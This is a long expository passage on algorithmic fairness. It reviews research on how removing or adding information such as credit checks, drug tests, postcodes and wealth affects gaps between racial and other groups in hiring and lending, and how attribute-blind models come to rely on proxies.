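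Weak enforcement could explain why a large effect on callbacks might not show up in employment. Employers can run early background checks secretly, and Kaestner and Wang cite a survey around Minneapolis and St Paul in which 21% of businesses still illegally had the question on their forms in 2016. These employers still had the information, so they had no new reason to use race. The callback experiment tests the incentive better because it followed companies that removed the question. How much the laws changed Black men's employment remains unsettled.

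Several states have also stopped employers from using credit reports to screen applicants. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans cut the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points, although Black Americans have lower credit scores on average and so might have been expected to benefit. In an earlier version, which Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening* summarises, they used the CPS and state unemployment-insurance records to compare workers whom the bans did and did not cover, by place, date and type of job.

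Bartik and Nelson attribute the result to how precise credit reports are compared with employers' other information, not to group averages. According to the University of Chicago's summary of *Deleting a Signal*, employers learned less from interviews with Black applicants than with others, so Black applicants lost more when employers could no longer check credit. Involuntary separations among newly hired Black workers also rose by 4 points, which suggests employers were making worse matches.

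The employer with noisy tests shows how this could work. Suppose it uses group averages and hires everyone whose estimated skill is at least 60. With four tests, it would hire about 13% of group B, whose average skill is 50. With one test, it would hire about 8%, because its estimates for members of B would bunch more closely around 50. It would hire half of group A in both cases, because A's average skill is 60.

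Other studies of credit-check bans focus on the people with bad credit, whom the laws were meant to help. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, found that the bans made financially distressed job-seekers about 28% more likely to find work. An earlier version of the paper found no statistically significant effect on minorities overall. *No More Credit Score*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found employment gains in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but relatively worse outcomes for Black workers. It also found that employers began asking for more education and experience. Employers who lose one feature may therefore turn to another lawful one rather than to race.

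These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a ban can help people with poor credit and still hurt Black applicants as a group, if Black applicants with good credit lose more than those with poor credit gain. The findings differ on whether Black workers lost overall, but an insignificant estimate for all minorities together does not rule out a loss of 3 points for Black job-seekers.

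### When employers gain a test

Drug testing gives employers more information about job applicants. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared states that passed different kinds of testing laws at different times. Laws that encouraged testing raised Black employment in the industries that tested by 7% to 30%, and raised relative wages by 1.4% to 13.0%, though many people had assumed that testing would reduce Black employment. Low-skilled Black men gained most. Wozniak also found signs that employers hired white women in place of Black workers when there was no testing.

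The gains seem to have come from correcting a false belief. Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013) reports that hiring managers believed drug use was more common among Black people, although 12% of Black respondents and 13% of white respondents reported using drugs in a national survey that Wozniak cites. If the survey was right, race was not a useful clue to drug use even before testing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would not predict this discrimination, because it concerns firms that know the true averages.

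Where employers' beliefs are accurate, a new test may leave the racial mix of hires unchanged. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a job test over about a year. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but Autor and Scarborough detected no change in minority hiring. Median tenure was more than 10% longer among workers hired with the test, and the productivity gains were similar for minority and other workers.

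The most plausible explanation, they argue, is that both the test and the informal screening were unbiased. Store managers' average opinion of minority applicants was already about as low as the test results implied, so the test helped them choose better individuals without lowering their opinion of the group. In the essay example, the effect of reading the essays also depends on how the college admitted students before. Reading them lowers D's share from 50% if the college had been admitting at random, but raises it from zero if the college had been using group membership.

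### From employers to trained models

Human employers and trained models may respond differently to the same incentive. In Agan and Starr's experiment, some applicants had a high-school diploma and others had a GED, an equivalency certificate for people who did not finish school. According to J-PAL, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet employers called back applicants with GEDs as often as those with diplomas. A model trained to predict criminal records from these applications would have given considerable weight to the GED and less to race. The employers' behaviour shows that people turn to race when they lose information, but it probably overstates how much a model would gain from using race if it had other good predictors.

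The same is true of drug use. If the two groups used drugs at similar rates, race would not help a model trained on accurate records to predict drug use, but managers went on believing that it did. The retailer's managers are a better guide to what a model would do, because their judgements seem to have been right on average.

An employer can usually also guess an applicant's race from a name or an interview. An attribute-blind model lacks these inputs, so a firm using one can act on the incentive only through other features that reveal group membership. Studies of employers who can see race are therefore better evidence on whether the incentive exists than on whether a firm could act on it through such a model.

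Many firms give a model's prediction to a person who makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that removing the protected attribute can then increase disparities between groups. If a firm applies the predictions directly, leaving out group membership reduces the difference in treatment between people who are otherwise alike. But if the person deciding wrongly believes that one group performs worse, a prediction made without group membership gives them no information that would correct that belief.

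Gillis and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants estimated on average that women had done worse, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in their estimates was indistinguishable from zero. In the preliminary analysis, the error came mainly from misunderstanding how the link between education and maths scores differed between men and women, rather than from simply marking women down compared with men of the same age and education.

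## How does optimisation find proxies for a protected attribute?

An attribute-blind model has no column for race or sex, but if one group repaid loans more often than another, any feature that helps tell the groups apart can improve the model's predictions.

### The two-factor formula

Let P(a | x) be the proportion of applicants with features x who belong to group a. As before, p(x, a) is the probability that someone in group a with those features will repay. The most accurate prediction an attribute-blind model can make for these applicants is

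p(x) = Σ P(a | x) × p(x, a),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use this formula to explain how an insurer that ignores a protected attribute can still end up charging for it. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so it doesn't depend on how the firm trains the model.

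Group membership enters through two factors: how well the features reveal group, and how much group still predicts once the features are known. With two groups, a little algebra separates them:

p(x) = neutral prediction + [P(A | x) − P(A)] × [p(x, A) − p(x, B)].

The neutral prediction averages p(x, A) and p(x, B), weighted by each group's share of all applicants, so it doesn't use what x reveals about group membership. The proxy effect is the product of the two brackets. It is zero if the features reveal nothing about group membership, or if group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known, however much they reveal about it.

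A new feature can shrink the right-hand bracket, which is the effect people have in mind when they expect extra features to make a model fairer. The same feature can also enlarge the left-hand bracket, as people expect when they think the model will rebuild the protected attribute.

### A postcode, then wealth

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. Members of A repay 90% of the time and members of B 70%. The lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so it expects a profit only when the probability of repayment is above 0.75. With no features, it predicts a probability of 0.80 for everyone, approves everyone and earns an average of 0.20 per applicant.

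The lender then adds postcodes. The city has two districts, and 90% of A live in the north while 90% of B live in the south. Where people live has no effect of its own on whether they repay. Suppose the lender's records cover 500 past borrowers from each group. The north has 450 borrowers from A and 50 from B, and 440 of these 500 repaid. In the south, 360 out of 500 repaid. The model therefore predicts a repayment probability of 0.88 for northerners and 0.72 for southerners, and the lender refuses everyone in the south. It now approves 90% of A and 10% of B, and its profit rises to 0.26 per applicant.

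Nobody intended to exclude group B. The training data didn't record group membership, and the training program never estimated it. The program used postcode because repayment rates differed between postcodes, and it would have done the same if a flood in one district had caused the difference.

Finally, the lender finds out which applicants are wealthy. Wealthy people repay 95% of the time and others 55%, whatever their group or district. In group A, 87.5% are wealthy, compared with 37.5% in group B, which explains all of the original difference in repayment between the groups. Northerners and southerners with the same wealth repay at the same rate, so the postcode no longer affects the prediction.

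| Features | Predictions | Approved in A | Approved in B | Outcome gap | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.20 |
| Postcode | 0.88 or 0.72 | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 0.26 |
| Postcode and wealth | 0.95 or 0.55 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 50 points | 0.50 |

Profit rises at each step, while the gap rises and then falls. If the data cost nothing, a profit-maximising lender would take both steps. But if it could buy only the postcodes, it would stop where the gap is widest.

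Adding wealth as a feature ends the proxy effect, even though it makes group easier to infer. If wealth and district are unrelated within each group, about 98% of southerners who aren't wealthy belong to B, compared with 90% of all southerners. But the lender would gain nothing by inferring group more accurately.

Checking calibration within each group can reveal the proxy, whereas measuring reliance on group membership cannot, because that reliance is zero for any attribute-blind model. The postcode model predicts a repayment rate of 0.88 for members of B who live in the north, but they repay at 0.70. It predicts 0.72 for members of A who live in the south, but they repay at 0.90. The model refuses these members of A loans because most of their neighbours belong to B.

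A lender that could use group directly would approve all of A and none of B, and earn 0.30. The postcode therefore gives the blind lender 0.06 of the 0.10 that knowing group would add. If the postcode matched group less than 75% of the time, it would add nothing, because both predictions would stay above the threshold and the lender would go on approving everyone. But when a lender or insurer sets individual prices, even a small proxy effect changes what people pay.

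### How weak clues combine

Several features can together act as a proxy even if none is as revealing as that postcode. Suppose the lender has nine features, each of which correctly indicates an applicant's group 70% of the time, independently of the others. With any one of them alone, the predictions are 0.84 and 0.76, so the lender approves everyone. With all nine, it refuses anyone for whom at least six indicate B, which excludes 73% of B and 3% of A.

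If the lender then deletes four of the nine features, it still refuses 53% of B and 3% of A. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) similarly argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that an AI system barred from using the most obvious proxies will find less intuitive ones. Real features overlap, so nine of them would usually reveal less about group membership than nine independent ones.

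Some features reveal a person's group only in combination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance alone may be weak evidence of someone's sex, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. Adding age to the model would turn a fairly harmless feature into part of a proxy. A flexible model can also build combinations that a simple scorecard cannot.

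In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) found such a combination in real data. They trained a linear model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, after removing those that measured race directly. They measured race as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents, and association as the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The single variable most closely associated with race scored 0.73, while a weighted combination of 58 variables within the model scored 0.85.

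The model's predictions also correlated more strongly with race (0.65) than crime did (0.48). Some of that increase is expected, because predictions leave out the random variation that weakens crime's correlation with race. The study shows that a model can build a strong proxy for race without being designed to. The size of the proxy effect remains unclear, because the study does not show whether race would still have predicted crime once the 90 variables were known. The data also describe communities, whose racial make-up may be easier to infer than one person's race.

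### Where the argument came from

Hardt's *How big data is unfair* (2014), an influential early essay on this problem for general readers, responds to a claim that Chicago's predictive policing software had nothing to do with race because it consisted of equations. Hardt replied that the whole appeal of machine learning is that it can infer missing attributes from those that are present. Race and gender are typically "redundantly encoded" in any sufficiently rich set of features, and nothing stops a learning algorithm from discovering them. Hardt wrote that we should expect it to do so if the protected attribute is correlated with the outcome.

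The two-factor formula makes that last condition stricter by requiring that group still predict repayment after the model has taken the other features into account. In the lending example, group is correlated with repayment throughout, yet the proxy effect is zero at the final step, when the features reveal group best. Features rich enough to encode race might also explain why racial groups repay at different rates. The essay gives no reason to think that either will happen first.

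Hardt's essay recommends Barocas and Selbst (2016), *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, for a fuller treatment. Barocas and Selbst argue that data mining can discover surprisingly useful regularities that are really preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality. They warn that even extremely careful data miners can unintentionally produce models that pick out proxies for protected classes (quoted in Tschantz, 2022, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*). They also thought American employers would often have a good legal defence, because such models rely on traits relevant to the job.

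Neither work offers a cut-off for when a correlation with race becomes worrying, and Hardt says no principled one exists. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, adds that it is equally unclear when a feature is relevant enough to justify using it despite such a correlation. The formula helps with part of this problem, because it shows that wealth has no proxy effect in the example despite its strong correlation with group. It does not determine whether a lender should use wealth when doing so produces a 50-point gap in approvals.

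### What counts as proxy discrimination?

Tschantz compares the definitions of a proxy that researchers and lawyers use. Some require only that the feature can reveal the protected attribute. Others also require that the model uses the feature. Prince and Schwarcz further require that the feature is useful to the firm at least partly because it reveals the protected attribute. The lending example meets some of these definitions but not others.

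| Definition | Postcode, before the lender knows wealth | Postcode, after | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can reveal group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It can reveal group, and the model uses it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model uses it because it reveals group | Yes | No | No |

Capacity alone is a very broad criterion for a proxy. Tschantz considers a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is associated with race, but calling the test a proxy for race would be odd because it bears directly on the disease.

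An intuitive way to test whether a feature is a proxy in the narrower sense is to give the model the protected attribute and see whether the feature still matters. Prince and Schwarcz discuss an insurer that uses membership of a Facebook group to predict health claims. They expect that membership would stop predicting claims if the model also had applicants' genetic predispositions to cancer. In the lending example, adding applicants' protected group would likewise make the postcode useless but leave the effect of wealth unchanged.

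The check can mislead when two features carry nearly the same information. Some training methods, such as ridge regression, divide the weight between them. Tschantz shows that each feature can then look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor adds second. Someone has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which feature is the proxy.

Another approach starts from that knowledge. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025) defines a proxy using stated background facts, such as a known link between certain attributes and gender. The paper proves that, under this definition, there is no proxy if those facts do not mention the protected attribute. An auditor using this definition can therefore find only proxies that rest on links somebody has already written down.

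Only some legal definitions of discrimination depend on intent. Under European Union law, direct discrimination requires no intent and usually allows no justification, according to Weerts and colleagues. But the courts look for an "inextricable" link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, like the one between pregnancy and sex. British courts have held that everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The postcode model would not meet that test because a tenth of group A also lives in the south. A claimant would probably have to argue indirect discrimination instead, which a firm can try to justify.

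Tschantz concludes that no single definition captures what a proxy is, and doubts that anyone could write a workable ban on proxies as such. A ban would have to use an artificially narrow definition or else rule out almost all classification.

### Finding proxies in a model

Lenders still need some way to screen their features. Yeom and colleagues search a linear model for combinations of its terms that are influential and closely associated with the protected attribute. They measure influence by how much the combination varies compared with the model's predictions. They use an optimisation program to find the most influential combination above a chosen level of association, which took less than a second on their data.

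The search found only weak proxies for race in an approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Much of what it found came from gang membership, one of the model's eight inputs. The contrast with the 90-variable crime model fits the worry about rich data, but these are only two cases, and the models differed in which variables they used as well as how many.

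Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either cut-off much above 0.05. Wealth in the lending example has an association of 0.27 with group, so their method would flag it. The method lets the user exempt one variable that has a good justification, such as a direct causal link to the outcome. It can show where a disparity comes from, but a person must still judge whether using the feature responsible is acceptable.

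Simpler screens check one feature at a time. Weerts and colleagues tried one on the Adult dataset, which contains 1994 census records for 48,842 Americans. They used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The score for sex and family relationship was only 0.271 on a scale they describe as running from 0 to 1, even though almost everyone recorded as a husband was male and almost everyone recorded as a wife was female. The score was low because it averages over all the relationship values, and others, such as "not in family", reveal much less about sex.

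Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for a feature's most revealing values instead of its average association. The test divides the feature's values into regions, such as ten bands of income, and finds the region with the highest proportion of people from a given group. It flags the feature if that proportion reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants. B is a Bayes factor: how many times more likely a member of the group is to fall in the region than a non-member. The firm chooses the value of B that counts as strong evidence. With B = 19, the cut-off is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A flat cut-off of 95% would demand a Bayes factor of about 614 for the smaller group, so the test would rarely flag anything that revealed it.

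In simulated data, Sharma created a feature in which one narrow band of values revealed group membership. At the strongest setting, 91% of people in the most revealing region belonged to the group, but the feature's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02. A firm that screened features by correlation would have missed this feature.

Sharma also trains a second model to adjust a flagged feature so that it reveals less about group membership. The adjustment for each person depends on their other features, and the firm needs group data only during training. In Californian census data, education was a weak proxy for the category "some other race", because people in that category were over-represented among those without a high-school diploma. Removing education from a model of income lowered its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from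 0.896 to 0.887. One type of adjuster, at its three stronger settings, kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that removal would have lost. The highest proportion of the group in any region fell from 29% to between 14% and 24%.

The framework measures only how well a feature reveals group membership, and by design it leaves out the outcome. In the lending example, living in the south is nine times as common in group B as in group A, and not being wealthy is five times as common. With the threshold B = 19, used in Sharma's simulations, both features pass, although postcode alone excludes nine-tenths of group B. With the threshold B = 3, used in the education experiment, the test flags both features, even though wealth has no proxy effect.

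It also checks features one at a time. Being a southerner who isn't wealthy is 45 times as common in B as in A, so two features that each pass at 19 can together reveal far more than the limit allows. Sharma acknowledges this and leaves combinations to separate tests for disparate impact. Upstart, an online lending company that employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

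### Does removing inputs help?

Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, simulated what happens when a mortgage lender removes race and its closest correlates. They started from data on mortgage applications in Boston in 1990, which recorded approvals but not defaults, so they simulated the defaults. They trained a model on 2,000 applicants, with about fifty variables each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 others.

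With race as an input, predicted default rates differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Removing race barely changed these differences. When Gillis and Spiess also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

Gillis and Spiess built the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default. Once the other variables were known, race added no information about default, so removing it was never likely to change much. The remaining gap is therefore more like the gap that wealth produces in the lending example than the one that the postcode produces, and it isn't evidence that the model had rebuilt race from the other variables. The simulation shows that deleting race need not reduce an outcome gap, but it can't show how much proxies contribute in real lending. Gillis and Spiess say that readers should not treat its numbers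 as real-world observations.

They also argue that removing race can widen a gap, though the comparison of the three models does not demonstrate this. Their example is a credit score that gives too little credit for loans from outside the mainstream banks, which minority borrowers may use more often. Suppose that 60% of applicants with low scores belong to B, and that these applicants repay 80% of the time, compared with 60% for low scorers in A. A blind lender predicts a repayment probability of 0.72 for all low scorers and refuses them all. If it knew their group, it would approve those from B. Blindness hurts low scorers from B in this case because they repay more often than low scorers from A.

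A firm can instead keep the features and remove the proxy effect by using the neutral prediction from the two-factor formula. Actuaries call the insurance version a discrimination-free price. In the lending example, the neutral prediction is 0.80 for both postcodes, so the lender approves everyone and its profit falls from 0.26 back to 0.20. The correction has no effect once the lender knows applicants' wealth.

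Calculating a neutral prediction, however, requires data on how repayment differs between groups among people with the same features, which the firm may be unable to collect or use. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, suggest that a trusted third party could hold a deliberately scrambled version of each customer's protected attribute and help to train the pricing model. The insurer would never see the true attribute, and the third party could correct statistically for the scrambling.

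## What decides whether new information narrows or widens the gap between groups?

In the examples so far, adding data on savings opened a 40-point gap in approvals, adding a postcode opened an 80-point gap, and adding data on wealth then cut that gap to 50 points. Several theorems show when to expect extra features to widen or narrow the gap, based on what the firm believed beforehand, how well its features describe each group, and what more information would cost.

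### Correcting a mistaken belief

In the model by Escudé and colleagues, firms may have wrong beliefs about a group's skill, whereas the employer with noisy tests knew each group's true average. Firms know which group a worker belongs to, see a signal of skill, such as a CV or a test score, and combine that signal with their belief about the group. Each firm gives a worker the task in which it expects that worker to produce most, and competition forces it to pay the full expected value of the work. The groups have the same true distribution of skill, so any gap in average pay comes from beliefs or information.

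More information then changes a group's average pay in two ways:

change in average pay = gain from better matching + correction of beliefs.

The gain from matching workers to tasks is never negative, because a firm that learns more can always leave workers in their current tasks. Correcting firms' beliefs about a group normally raises the group's pay if firms had underrated it and lowers its pay if they had overrated it.

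In the paper's example, workers have either high or low skill. A high-skilled worker produces 1 in a demanding task and 3/4 in a routine one, while a low-skilled worker produces 0 and 1/4. Suppose three-quarters of a group have high skill, but firms believe that only a quarter do. Without a test, firms expect an average of 1/4 from the demanding task and 3/8 from the routine one, so they give everyone the routine task and pay 3/8. With a perfect test, firms learn that these workers produce 5/8 on average in the routine task, and moving the high-skilled ones to the demanding task raises that average by another 3/16.

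In the overrated group, a quarter have high skill, but firms believe that three-quarters do. Firms start by giving everyone the demanding task.

| | Underrated group | Overrated group |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay without a test | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Correction of beliefs | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| Gain from better matching | +3/16 | +3/16 |
| Average pay with a perfect test | 13/16 | 7/16 |

The overrated group loses pay even though the firm now uses its workers better. Wozniak's findings on drug testing fit the first column, because testing seems to have corrected a false belief about Black applicants.

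If beliefs are accurate, the correction is zero and more information cannot lower a group's average pay. A model trained on accurate, representative records should be close to this case. Mistaken beliefs matter more when people make the decisions or when the records are wrong (label bias).

### When information narrows a pay gap

Since information corrects beliefs, one might expect it to narrow any pay gap that beliefs have caused. Escudé and colleagues prove that it does if firms have the same kind of signal for both groups and five conditions hold:

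1. A more skilled worker produces more in every task.
2. A higher signal always points towards higher skill.
3. Firms overrate the group they think more highly of, or judge it correctly.
4. Firms underrate the other group, or judge it correctly.
5. The new information is too slight to change anyone's task.

They also give a counterexample for each condition, in which that condition fails and the other four hold. The table shows the pay gaps in these examples, calculated with specific numbers where the paper allows a range. The gap is the average pay of the group that firms think more highly of, minus the average pay of the other group.

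| Condition that fails | What happens instead | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only task suits low-skilled workers better | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | The signal shows only whether a worker has middling skill | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Firms underrate both groups | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 4 | Firms overrate both groups | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 5 | A better test changes who gets a high-stakes task | 1.49 | 1.58 |

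The first counterexample is weaker than the others because most people would say that its gap closes. The group that firms think less of starts with higher pay, so the gap is negative, and perfect information raises it to zero by making pay equal.

In the second case, the underrated group has more middling workers than firms believed. Firms had been paying everyone in the group 1.25. With the signal, they pay middling workers 1 and the rest 1.33. Average pay falls slightly because middling workers are more common than firms expected. Firms don't learn from the signal that they had also underestimated the number of highly skilled workers.

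The third and fourth cases are probably the most relevant to hiring, because employers can easily underestimate two groups at once. In the third, three-quarters of each group have high skill, but firms believe the share is a quarter in one group and a sixth in the other. A test that is right 75% of the time raises average pay by 0.100 in the first group and 0.091 in the second, so the pay gap widens in favour of the group with the better reputation.

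In the fifth case, a firm gains 4 by giving the high-stakes task to a high-skilled worker and loses 4 by giving it to a low-skilled one. As the test's accuracy rises from 69% to 80%, firms stop giving this task to low scorers from the overrated group, which avoids expensive mistakes. They still don't give it to high scorers from the underrated group, so that group gains much less.

Nearly complete information narrows an existing gap whether or not the five conditions hold, because a firm that can see each worker's skill doesn't need to rely on beliefs about the worker's group. How complete the information must be depends on the firm's tasks and beliefs. A firm that adds a tenth feature could therefore still widen the gap, even if a perfect test would close it.

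The same theorems apply to comparisons between equally skilled members of the two groups when firms are right about each group as a whole. A skilled member of a group with a low average is then like an underrated worker. But the theorems assume that firms can see group membership, so they describe attribute-blind models less well.

### When equal errors mean worse predictions

The conditions are different when the gap is in error rates rather than in an outcome such as pay. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure accuracy by each group's error rate and unfairness by the difference between the two groups' rates. They ask which combinations of accuracy and unfairness are possible with a given set of features.

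The answer depends on how the groups' error rates compare under two rules, the one that makes the fewest errors for group A and the one that makes the fewest for group B. The features are group-balanced if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule. They are group-skewed towards A if A has a lower error rate than B even under B's best rule. Balance can arise when features predict equally well in both groups but mean different things in each. Skew can arise when features mean the same thing in both groups but are noisier for one, as when a hospital keeps better records on richer patients.

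When the features are balanced, someone who wants low error rates and a small gap between groups has no reason to accept a rule that makes more errors for both groups. They might accept such a rule when the features are skewed, if they care enough about the gap.

The savings example is skewed. Suppose wrongly approving someone counts the same as wrongly refusing them. The best rule for either group is to approve only people with savings, which misclassifies 9% of A and 25% of B. To equalise the error rates without using group membership, the lender would have to refuse 44% of savers at random, and would then misclassify 45% of each group.

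Screening off removes a firm's interest in group membership, but it can also make the gap in error rates hard to close with the features the firm has. Liang and colleagues show that if the features screen off group membership, and the designer can choose any rule based on them, a single rule is the most accurate for both groups. Unless that rule already has the smallest possible gap, the designer can narrow the gap only by raising both error rates.

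The remedy would do less harm if the lender used group membership. It could then refuse about a fifth of the savers in A, raising A's error rate to 25%, the same as B's. An error rate of 25% in both groups is better than 45% in both, but B would gain nothing from this remedy, and American law would forbid it if the groups were races.

### When a ban makes everyone worse off

A regulator usually doesn't write a lender's model, but it can restrict the inputs by banning a feature, grouping its values into broad bands or adding noise to it. Liang and colleagues analyse a regulator who cares about error rates and the gap in them between groups, and a lender who cares only about accuracy.

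The regulator's power is limited because a lender can ignore poor data. In the savings example, a lender with no data would approve everyone and be wrong about 10% of A and 30% of B. No restriction on inputs could therefore make the lender accept an error rate of 45%. Blurring the savings data could reduce the gap from 16 points to about 14, or to 10 if the regulator could blur it differently for each group.

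The published paper concludes that when inputs are not group-skewed, banning group membership or other informative inputs is strictly worse for every regulator of this kind. A 2024 draft gives the conditions in more detail. Provided that each group's best rule is more accurate overall than having no data, it shows that:

- Banning group membership makes every such regulator worse off if, and only if, the remaining features are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error rate than the other under its own best rule.
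- If group membership is available, banning another feature makes every such regulator worse off, so long as that feature would change the best decision for some people in each group.

Banning a test can help when group membership is unavailable. Suppose that half of each group would repay, and that a test distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones perfectly in A but is right only 60% of the time in B. Without the test, the lender is wrong about half of each group. With it, the error rate falls to zero in A and 40% in B. A regulator who cares above all about the gap would ban the test. But if the regulator could use group membership, it could add noise to A's results until both error rates were 40%, which is better for both groups than the ban.

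These results compare banning a feature with the best possible way of blurring the data. They do not show that giving a firm the raw feature, as usually happens, is better than banning it. According to the draft, now that American colleges cannot consider race in admissions, those most concerned about gaps between groups may have a reason to ignore test scores too.

Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two medical datasets. In the first, which covers 48,784 patients, the task was to predict who would develop many chronic illnesses. The most accurate rule for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them but only 1.9% of white patients, so the features were skewed towards white patients. In the second, the task was to predict which people with diabetes would return to hospital. Error rates for men and women were about 39% whichever group the rule was designed for, so maximising accuracy barely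 conflicted with equalising error rates.

An estimated gap can also be due to chance. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops statistical tests of whether excluding a feature is optimal and whether a less discriminatory alternative to an existing model exists. The second test could matter in disparate-impact cases, where a plaintiff can rebut a business justification by showing that another practice would serve the firm as well with less disparity.

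### Uncertainty falls harder on one group

Equally accurate predictions can still lead a lender to refuse more good borrowers in one group. For any group,

share of good borrowers approved = (repayment rate among those approved × share approved) / share who would repay.

In the savings example, approved applicants repay equally often in both groups. But applicants who would repay are approved less often in B, because the lender approves only half of B even though 70% would repay.

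Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, calls this pattern the "disparate impact of uncertainty". Reich proves that if predictions are imperfect and one group has fewer good borrowers, a lender can avoid the pattern in only two ways. It can approve enough people from that group that their share of approvals exceeds their share of good borrowers. Or it can predict that group's outcomes better, so that its approvals are at least as reliable as the other group's and its refusals are more reliable.

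Deleting group membership from the data does not solve the problem. If the quantities are normally distributed and group membership adds no information about ability once the features are known, predictions still lean towards the group mean, as they did for the employer with noisy tests. This happens because features such as income differ between the groups. The effect weakens as the features capture more of the variation in ability within a group.

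Reich illustrates this with two groups whose average ability is 0 and −1, where anyone above 0 is qualified. If the features capture half of the variation in each group, a lender with a strict cutoff of 1 approves 29% of qualified people in the higher group and 9% in the lower. If better data captures 80% of the variation in the lower group, its approval rate rises to 23%. With a lenient cutoff of −1, the same improvement raises the lower group's rate from 88% to 98%, compared with 97% in the higher group.

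Better data also changes how many people the lender approves, because a group's predictions spread further from its average. At the strict cutoff, approvals in the lower group rise from 2.3% to 5.7%. If the cutoff were below that group's average, better data would reduce its approvals, because more of its predictions would fall below the cutoff.

Reich tested the idea on an American household survey, comparing people with and without education beyond high school. People counted as creditworthy if they had paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014. A model using only assets, debt and income approved fewer creditworthy people in the less educated group at every cutoff. Reich then gave the lender much richer data on that group alone, including food security and family structure. The lender approved more of the group's creditworthy members and almost the same share of creditworthy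 people in the other group as before. Profit rose at every assumed cost of default, before subtracting the cost of the data.

By comparison, setting separate cutoffs to equalise the two rates lowered the rate for the more educated group and often reduced profit. The results are good evidence that fairness and profit can improve together when a firm adds data about the people it understands least, but they come from a simulation that used survey answers in place of loans. The lender also had to know who was in the less educated group to apply the richer model, and doing the same by race would mean using a protected attribute.

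### Which features would help?

More data does not always mean more features. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's average error into three parts, so that the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

N is noise, the error that would remain even with the best possible model of the available features. B is statistical bias, the error that arises because the chosen type of model cannot fit the true pattern. V is variance, the error that arises because the model depends on which sample of training data was used.

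A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more training records can reduce variance, but only new features can reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups, a model without new features can be expected to equalise their errors only by adding bias or variance, which makes it predict worse than it could.

Adding features can increase variance, particularly for a small group. Suppose a firm fits a separate linear model for each group, with 10,000 records for one and 200 for the other. Twenty new features reduce the noise in both groups from 100 to 95. Estimating their effects adds about 0.2 to the average squared error in the large group, but about 10 in the small one. The large group's error therefore falls to about 95, while the small group's rises to about 105. The gap widens even though the features are equally informative about both groups, because the firm has too few records from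 the small group to estimate their effects well.

To find useful features, Chen and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar people in which one group's error rate is much higher than the other's. If outcomes within a cluster vary for no visible reason, the firm is probably missing a feature that would tell those people apart.

Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, offer a more direct method for a firm that buys data from a vendor. They measure accuracy by AUC, which for a lender reflects how well the model ranks good borrowers above bad ones. If scores are normally distributed among good and bad borrowers, with means m₁ and m₀ and variances v₁ and v₀,

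AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A useful feature separates the two means without adding much spread, and tells the lender something that the existing score doesn't.

In the fairAUC procedure, the lender sends the vendor its customers' scores and repayment records. The vendor returns summary statistics showing how each available feature varies with both. The lender buys the feature that would most increase AUC for the group with the lower AUC, retrains its model, and repeats the process for whichever group now has the lower AUC.

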